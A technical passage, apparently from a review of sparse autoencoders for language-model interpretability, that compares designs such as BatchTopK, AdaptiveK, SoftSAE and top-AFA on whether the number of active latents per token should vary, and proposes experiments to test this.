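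Comparing dictionaries within classes of token would show where a gain from variable counts comes from. The classes could be BOS, other high-norm tokens, the first ten ordinary positions and the rest, or different kinds of text. Suppose BatchTopK uses an average of 24 latents per token in one half of the tokens and 40 in the other. The experiment should then compare its error in the first half with that of a TopK dictionary at $k=24$, and its error in the second half with that of one at $k=40$. If the errors are equal in both halves, the whole gain at a mean of 32 comes from moving latents between the two classes. If BatchTopK is still better, it either has better directions or allocates latents well within each class. Comparing it with TopK at $k=32$ in each half would show which tokens BatchTopK reconstructs worse.

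The most detailed design compares the two dictionaries token by token, plotting the difference in count against the difference in error. This shows how much BatchTopK reduces error on tokens that gain latents and how much it increases error on tokens that lose them. The comparison has to be paired because difficult tokens can have both more latents and more error, so a plot of the variable-count dictionary's error against its count could slope upwards even if each extra latent reduced the error. Also plotting the error relative to each token's starting error would reveal gains that exist only on high-error tokens.

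A HierarchicalTopK dictionary would let researchers do this with less compute, since one set of directions works at every count up to 128. For each token, a researcher could measure the error with 1, 2, 3 and more latents to obtain the curve $e_x(k)$ assumed in the theory section. The same curves would give the error with a fixed count, the error with a threshold, and the lowest error that any allocation with the same mean could reach, as long as latents enter in order of size. The gap between the fixed-count error and the lowest error is the most that a variable count could reduce the error at inference with those directions.

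This test would not measure any effect of variable counts on the directions learned in training. Measuring that effect requires training separate TopK and BatchTopK dictionaries, running each with both selection rules on the same tokens, and measuring mean L0 again. It also requires several training runs of each, because the differences in the recent comparisons are small enough that they could be due to chance.

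## Experiments that change how each token's count is set

In BatchTopK and JumpReLU dictionaries, a token's count of active latents depends only on how many activation values exceed a threshold. Some newer designs set the count by an explicit rule, which allows a more direct test of whether the count should depend on the input.

A good test needs a control that shuffles the dictionary's counts among tokens, which keeps the mean L0 and the spread but breaks any link with the input. In the earlier example of easy and hard tokens, the mean error is 2.5 when easy tokens get 8 latents and hard ones get 24, 5.31 when every token gets 16, and 11.3 when the counts of 8 and 24 go to tokens at random. Random counts do worse than a fixed count because losing 8 latents raises a token's error more than gaining 8 lowers it. A rule can therefore beat shuffled counts and still do worse than a fixed count,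 so researchers need both comparisons.

Shuffling after training tests only how the rule allocates latents. Researchers would also have to train a dictionary with random counts to find out whether the learned directions benefit merely from training with varied counts. None of the four designs discussed here has been tested with either control, so the evidence on what causes their results is indirect.

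### Counts from a predicted complexity score

In *AdaptiveK*, Yao, Zhang and Du (2025) gave more latents to activations from more complex texts. They first had the language model GPT-4.1-mini rate the complexity of 260,000 passages from the Pile on a scale of 0 to 10. The rating is a weighted average of six scores: 25% for the density of concepts, 20% each for vocabulary and syntax, 15% for specialised knowledge, and 10% each for logical structure and reliance on outside context.

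They then fitted a linear probe, which predicts the rating $c$ from a weighted sum of the entries in the activation at the passage's last token. On Pythia-70M, the predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.72 and were typically off by 1.4 points. Two nonlinear methods did about equally well. On Gemma-2-2B, the correlation rose to 0.81 at layer 22.

A sigmoid, an S-shaped function, converts the predicted rating into a count. With the default settings, the formula is

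$$k(c)=20+\frac{300}{1+e^{-6(c/10-0.5)}}.$$

A predicted rating of 3.18 gives a count of 95 latents, and a rating of 6.05 gives 216. The dictionary then keeps the $k(c)$ largest pre-activations, as TopK does. The number of active latents can still be lower than $k(c)$. One passage had a count of 298 but only 242 active latents, presumably because the other 56 pre-activations weren't positive.

The probe is trained first, then frozen for the first 90% of the dictionary's training. Both train together for the last 10%. In plots for eight language models, AdaptiveK had lower error than seven other kinds of dictionary, including TopK and BatchTopK, at similar sparsity. All the dictionaries had 16,384 latents.

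The varying count is only one possible reason for this lead. AdaptiveK's loss also includes a small L1 penalty, which plain TopK lacks. Training also lasted only about 122 steps, because Yao and colleagues used one activation from each of 250,000 passages, in batches of 2,048. After so few steps, a design that learns quickly can look better even if it has no lasting advantage.

A more informative comparison varies the steepness of the sigmoid on Gemma-2-2B. A flat curve gives nearly every passage the same count, while a steep one spreads the counts widely. Changing the steepness also changes the mean L0, so the last column of the table estimates the effect of the extra latents alone on unexplained variance. The estimate starts from the flattest curve and uses another experiment in the paper, in which raising the upper limit from 320 to 480 increased the mean L0 from 214 to 313 and reduced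 the unexplained variance from 25.7% to 23.2%.

| Steepness | Range of counts | Mean L0 | Unexplained variance | Expected from the mean alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 143–225 | 188 | 26.2% | 26.2% |
| 4 | 118–267 | 203 | 25.9% | 25.7% |
| 6 | 96–291 | 214 | 25.7% | 25.3% |
| 8 | 80–304 | 222 | 25.7% | 25.1% |
| 12 | 58–315 | 232 | 25.8% | 24.8% |

The result falls further short of the estimate as the range widens. The differences are small and may partly be chance, but there is no sign that spreading the counts by complexity reduces error. If anything, spreading them seems to waste latents.

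One likely reason is that the rating describes a whole passage, while the dictionary reconstructs the activation of a single token. The last token of a difficult physics paper may be a comma. The activation at that comma contains some information about the paper, which is why the probe works, but reconstructing it doesn't necessarily take 300 latents.

Yao and colleagues also plot the ratings against the assigned counts and find a nearly linear relationship. Because the rule computes each count from the probe's predicted rating, this confirms that the probe predicts the ratings but can't show that complex texts need more latents. Showing that would require measuring how quickly the error falls as latents are added, separately for simple and complex texts.

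AdaptiveK also still requires choosing a sparsity level, although the paper presents avoiding that choice as an advantage. Someone has to set the lower and upper limits on each token's count, which were 20 and 320. Raising the upper limit to 640 nearly doubled the mean L0 and reduced the unexplained variance to 21.1%, a much larger effect than any change in steepness.

### Learning the count together with the dictionary

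The SoftSAE design of Stępień and colleagues has no complexity ratings. A small neural network reads the activation $x$ and outputs a count

$$\hat{k}(x)=k_{\max}\,\sigma(\text{MLP}(x)),$$

where $\sigma$ is a sigmoid between 0 and 1, and $k_{\max}$ is twice the target mean $k$. No token can therefore have more than twice the target.

Ordinary TopK gives no gradient for learning $\hat{k}$, because each latent is either kept or dropped. During most of training, SoftSAE instead multiplies each latent by a weight between 0 and 1. The weights add up to $\hat{k}$, and the largest latents get weights close to 1. A small increase in $\hat{k}$ mostly raises the weights of latents near the cut-off, and the resulting change in error shows whether a higher count would help.

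The soft weights also let the dictionary store information in latents whose weights are tiny but not zero. To prevent this, Stępień and colleagues freeze the count network near the end of training and switch to ordinary TopK with $\hat{k}$ rounded to a whole number. On Gemma-2-2B, this phase is the last 10,000 of about 146,000 steps.

The sparsity penalty depends only on the average count:

$$\lambda\,S=\frac{\lambda}{\beta}\ln\!\Big(1+e^{\beta(\mathbb{E}[\hat{k}]-k)}\Big).$$

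It is close to zero when the average is well below the target and rises with a slope of nearly $\lambda$ when it is well above. Treating each token's count as free to vary, the total loss is lowest when

$$-\frac{\partial e_x}{\partial \hat{k}}=\lambda\,\sigma\big(\beta(\mathbb{E}[\hat{k}]-k)\big).$$

The right-hand side is the same for every token, as the best allocation under a shared budget requires. SoftSAE should therefore come closer to that allocation than BatchTopK, which ranks latents only by activation value. It can still miss the best allocation if the count network predicts poorly or the upper limit is too low.

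SoftSAE reconstructed activations less accurately than TopK, which uses the same count for every token. The table gives results for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 16,384 latents. SoftSAE's mean L0 differed from its targets, so the last column estimates TopK's result at the same mean L0 by interpolating between the paper's TopK results, or extrapolating slightly in the first row.

| Target | SoftSAE's mean L0 | Unexplained by SoftSAE | Unexplained by TopK at that mean |
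|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18.0 | 17.9% | 17.7% |
| 40 | 36.7 | 15.4% | 14.6% |
| 80 | 74.4 | 12.6% | 12.0% |
| 160 | 152.7 | 10.9% | 9.7% |
| 320 | 302.4 | 8.0% | 7.5% |

BatchTopK happened to have almost the same mean L0 as SoftSAE in the last row, 302.3, and left only 7.2% unexplained. So a count that varied as a side effect of thresholds did better than one a network had learned to predict. On image embeddings from the vision model CLIP, SoftSAE and TopK were nearly tied.

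SoftSAE is trained mostly with soft weights but evaluated with hard ones, which could raise its error even if every count were ideal. These results therefore don't prove that the learned counts are bad. Running the trained dictionary with the same count for every token would show whether the learned counts help.

SoftSAE did better on some tests of the latents themselves. With a target of 160, its absorption score (lower is better) was 0.038, compared with 0.060 for TopK and 0.064 for BatchTopK. But Matryoshka dictionaries, whose counts come from an ordinary threshold, scored 0.004. In another test, researchers remove the latents tied to one concept and check whether only that concept is affected. With a target of 320, SoftSAE scored 0.250 and TopK scored 0.174, but with a target of 80, SoftSAE scored 0.017 and TopK scored 0.026.

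The soft weights alone could explain the improvements, because they let latents just below the cut-off learn, whereas TopK gives those latents no gradient from the main reconstruction. Stępień and colleagues did not train a version with soft weights but the same $\hat{k}$ for every token, which would have separated the effect of the soft weights from that of varying counts.

### Adding latents until the code is long enough

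Lee, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality*, derive the count from geometry. If an activation is a sum of directions that have length one and are at right angles to each other, its length equals the length of its code:

$$\|x\|_2^2=\sum_i f_i(x)^2 .$$

For each token, top-AFA subtracts a constant vector from the activation and measures the length of the result. It then ranks the positive latents from largest to smallest and keeps the number that brings the length of the code closest to this measured length. For example, latents with values 2.0, 1.4, 0.6 and 0.3 give code lengths of 2.00, 2.44, 2.51 and 2.53 as they are added one by one. If the measured length is 2.5, the rule keeps three latents. An additional loss term penalises the squared difference between the two lengths.

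Real dictionaries can't have all their directions at right angles, so Lee and colleagues prove a bound on how far the two lengths can differ. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two of the $h$ directions. Then

$$\frac{\|x\|_2^2}{1+\varepsilon(h-1)}\le\|f(x)\|_2^2\le\frac{\|x\|_2^2}{1-\varepsilon(h-1)}.$$

The upper limit holds only if $\varepsilon(h-1)$ is below 1. Their GPT-2 dictionaries have 12,288 directions in 768 dimensions, so $\varepsilon$ would have to be below 0.00008. A standard result in geometry, the Welch bound, shows that with so many directions $\varepsilon$ is at least

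$$\sqrt{\frac{12{,}288-768}{768\times 12{,}287}}\approx 0.035 .$$

No dictionary of this size can meet the condition, so the theorem sets no upper limit on the length of the code. The two lengths may still be similar in practice.

The rule also does nothing to encourage sparsity. In the ideal case, where the directions are at right angles, the code reaches the activation's full length only when the reconstruction is perfect. Top-AFA therefore keeps adding latents until little error remains, however many that takes. The results on layer 6 of GPT-2 fit this description. The fraction after "top-AFA" is the weight of the additional loss term.

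| Dictionary | Mean L0 | Normalised error |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 32 | 0.065 |
| TopK | 256 | 0.026 |
| TopK | 1,023 | 0.00017 |
| BatchTopK | 1,024 | 0.00017 |
| Top-AFA, 1/128 | 315 | 0.132 |
| Top-AFA, 1/64 | 1,110 | 0.029 |
| Top-AFA, 1/32 | 2,037 | 0.00016 |

Lee and colleagues report that top-AFA reconstructs better than TopK and BatchTopK on this layer. But at its lowest error, 0.00016, it uses 2,037 latents to describe a vector of 768 numbers, and the other rules do almost as well with half as many. When top-AFA uses 315 latents, its error is twice that of TopK with 32.

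The paper also presents top-AFA as a way to avoid choosing $k$, but it replaces that choice with the weight of the loss term. Changing this weight moved the mean L0 on this layer from 315 to 2,344. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that performance depends on the weight and that they saw an improvement only with the additional loss. The experiment therefore can't show that varying the count across tokens helps, especially since the paper reports only the mean count.

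### Limiting which latents can compete

Sampled-SAE, from Oozeer and colleagues, changes each token's count of active latents indirectly. It scores the latents in each batch, for instance by the overall size of their pre-activations, and applies BatchTopK only to the $k\ell$ that score highest.

The parameter $\ell$ limits how much counts can vary. A token can't have more active latents than the pool contains, so its count is at most $k\ell$. With $\ell=1$, the pool has $k$ latents, so the average can be $k$ per token only if every token activates all of them. If the latents' pre-activations are all positive, every token then has the same active latents and therefore the same count. As $\ell$ grows, the rule approaches ordinary BatchTopK.

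Changing $\ell$ also changes which latents are available, so it doesn't isolate the effect of varying counts. On layer 6 of Pythia-160M, BatchTopK had an FVU of 0.025, compared with 0.047 for a pool with $\ell=5$, scored by overall size. The smaller pool may have raised the error by limiting the counts, by excluding useful latents, or both.

Oozeer and colleagues included a control that picks the pool's latents at random, but it doesn't randomize the counts. With $\ell=4$, its FVU was 0.138, so choosing latents by size clearly helps reconstruction. In the probing tests, a classifier using a single latent detected known concepts with 74.3% accuracy for the pool scored by size, 68.8% for the random pool and 67.6% for BatchTopK. With ten latents, BatchTopK reached 87.6% and the size-scored pool 85.6%. The pool therefore changes how concentrated a concept is in individual latents, which has little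 to do with how many latents each token gets.

### Complexity, length and position

A count that rises with "complexity" may actually depend on something simpler, such as the norm of the activation vector or the token's position. Position can't explain the differences in AdaptiveK's main experiments, because every activation comes from the last token of a passage of the same length. The kind of text could explain them, since a particle physics paper and a casual web page differ in subject and vocabulary as well as in difficulty, and the complexity rating explicitly includes specialised knowledge. Yao and colleagues don't compare the counts with activation norms or report them separately for each source of text.

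Position affects the number of latents assigned when the probe reads other tokens. On Gemma-2-9B, AdaptiveK assigned 267 latents at position 10, 282 at position 100 and 290 at position 1,000. With the default formula, the rise from 267 to 290 corresponds to about one more point of predicted complexity. The direction agrees with the earlier finding that activations become more varied along a text, but the increase is only 9%, and most of it occurs within the first hundred tokens.

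These figures don't show that later tokens need more latents. The unexplained variance was 21% at position 10 and 17–18% from position 100 to 800, whereas Lieberum and colleagues found the lowest errors at the very start of a text. AdaptiveK's dictionary probably reconstructs early tokens badly because it trained only on tokens with a long context.

SoftSAE provides better evidence that a learned count can respond to content. The CLIP images with the highest counts mostly contained text or several objects, while those with the lowest mostly showed one object, often a bird, against a plain background. When Stępień and colleagues covered part of a high-count image with a black rectangle, the count fell. It fell further when they instead blurred the content or filled it in with background. They suspect that the rectangle's sharp edges register as new information.

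Each image has a single embedding, so position can't affect the count. The embedding's norm might, since plain squared error favours using more latents on vectors with larger norms, but the paper doesn't check this. For language, the paper gives only examples of texts with high and low counts, and reports no correlation with any independent measure of complexity. The image edits show what changes the count, but not whether the additional latents are useful.

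Top-AFA's count depends on the activation's length less than its stopping rule suggests. If the activation minus the constant vector becomes four times as long, every pre-activation becomes four times as large, and the code reaches the required length after the same number of latents. The count depends more on how evenly the length is distributed across latents. If their directions are at right angles, the count is 1 when one latent accounts for the whole length and 16 when 16 equally strong latents share it. This is a reasonable measure of complexity in theory, but in the trained dictionaries the count includes a very large number of weak latents.

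One could check all three designs by measurement, without further training. For each token, one would record the count, the norm, the position and the kind of text, then test whether the count still predicts how much error one more latent would remove after controlling for the other three.

### A penalty that pulls counts towards a target

Some JumpReLU dictionaries train under the opposite pressure, from the quadratic penalty on the gap between a token's count $N$ and a target $T$. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall and colleagues write it as

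$$\lambda\,\frac{2}{T}\,(N-T)^2 .$$

Its effect on the spread depends on whether the code squares each token's gap and then averages, or averages the counts and then squares. Squaring first penalises spread as well as a missed target, as the first section noted. Writing $N-T$ as $(N-\mu)+(\mu-T)$, with $\mu=\mathbb{E}[N]$, shows why, since the cross term averages to zero:

$$\mathbb{E}[(N-T)^2]=\mathrm{Var}(N)+(\mathbb{E}[N]-T)^2 .$$

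If the code instead averages the counts of $B$ independently drawn tokens before squaring, the expected value is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\bar{N}-T)^2\big]=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(N)}{B}+(\mathbb{E}[N]-T)^2 .$$

*Gemma Scope 2* uses batches of 4,096. Suppose the target is 100 active latents per token, and half of the tokens have 50 while the other half have 150. The squared gap from the target averages 2,500 when computed for each token, but only about 0.6 when computed from the batch mean. Averaging the counts over such a large batch before computing the gap removes almost all of the penalty on spread.

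The two versions also put different prices on an additional latent. Under the token-by-token penalty, the price for a token with $N$ active latents is

$$\frac{2\lambda}{T}\big(2(N-T)+1\big).$$

With a target of 100, the marginal penalty for activating one more latent is about $2\lambda$ for a token with 150 active latents and about $-2\lambda$ for one with 50. When the marginal penalty is negative, activating another latent lowers the loss even if it does nothing for the reconstruction. A BOS token that needs one latent would be under the strongest pressure to use more. Under the batch-mean version, the marginal penalty is about $4\lambda(\bar{N}-T)/T$ for every token. This is equivalent to the plain penalty with a coefficient that adjusts itself until the mean is close to the target.

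JumpReLU can respond to these prices only through its thresholds, because the L0 penalty gives the encoder and decoder weights no gradient. Under the plain penalty, a barely active latent removes $\lambda$ of error on average. Under the token-by-token quadratic penalty, that condition becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[I_i(x)\,\big|\,\pi_i(x)=\theta_i\big]=\frac{4\lambda}{T}\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[N(x)-T\,\big|\,\pi_i(x)=\theta_i\big].$$

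The right-hand side depends on how many latents are active on the tokens where latent $i$ is barely active. Suppose tokens in computer code have 150 active latents and tokens in prose have 50. Thresholds would rise for latents that occur mainly in code and fall for those mainly in prose, which would bring the two averages closer together. The penalty affects differences between tokens that use the same latents much less.

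Rajamanoharan and colleagues wrote the earlier version of this penalty as $\lambda(N/T-1)^2$. Its average is

$$\lambda\left[\frac{\mathrm{Var}(N)}{T^2}+\Big(\frac{\mathbb{E}[N]}{T}-1\Big)^2\right].$$

They set $\lambda$ to 1 and scaled the activations to a mean squared length of 1. If the standard deviation of the counts is half the target, the penalty on spread is 0.25, as much as leaving a quarter of the activations' mean squared length unreconstructed. If applied token by token, this penalty would strongly favour equal counts, but fidelity was about the same as with the plain penalty. The thresholds may have been unable to equalise the counts, as noted earlier, or equalising them may have barely reduced fidelity. The second explanation would fit the small differences between TopK and BatchTopK in most comparisons.

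### Which version the papers use

Both papers write the penalty for a single input, which suggests the token-by-token version. Rajamanoharan and colleagues also describe computing gradients over a batch and passing their mean to the optimiser. That would mean squaring before averaging, although they describe this procedure for the plain penalty.

The text of *Gemma Scope 2* is less clear. McDougall and colleagues say that the quadratic penalty targets a specific "expected sparsity", which could mean the batch mean. They also penalise latents that fire too often, which does require averages over a batch. Their equation suggests that the quadratic penalty is applied token by token, but this can't be confirmed without the training code.

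The published results can't settle it either, because both papers report only the mean L0. The weights of *Gemma Scope 2* are public, so anyone could measure the spread of its counts. An unusually narrow spread would suggest the token-by-token version. But comparing that spread with the original Gemma Scope's would not be conclusive, because the language models differ and *Gemma Scope 2* has an additional penalty that could change the spread by itself, since it can remove every latent that fires on more than 10% of tokens.

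A cleaner experiment would train two JumpReLU dictionaries on the same activations with matched mean L0, one squaring before averaging across tokens and the other averaging first. If squaring token by token clearly narrowed the spread without changing the error, variable counts would have little value for reconstruction on that model. If it raised the error, the increase would show how much reconstruction depends on letting counts vary.
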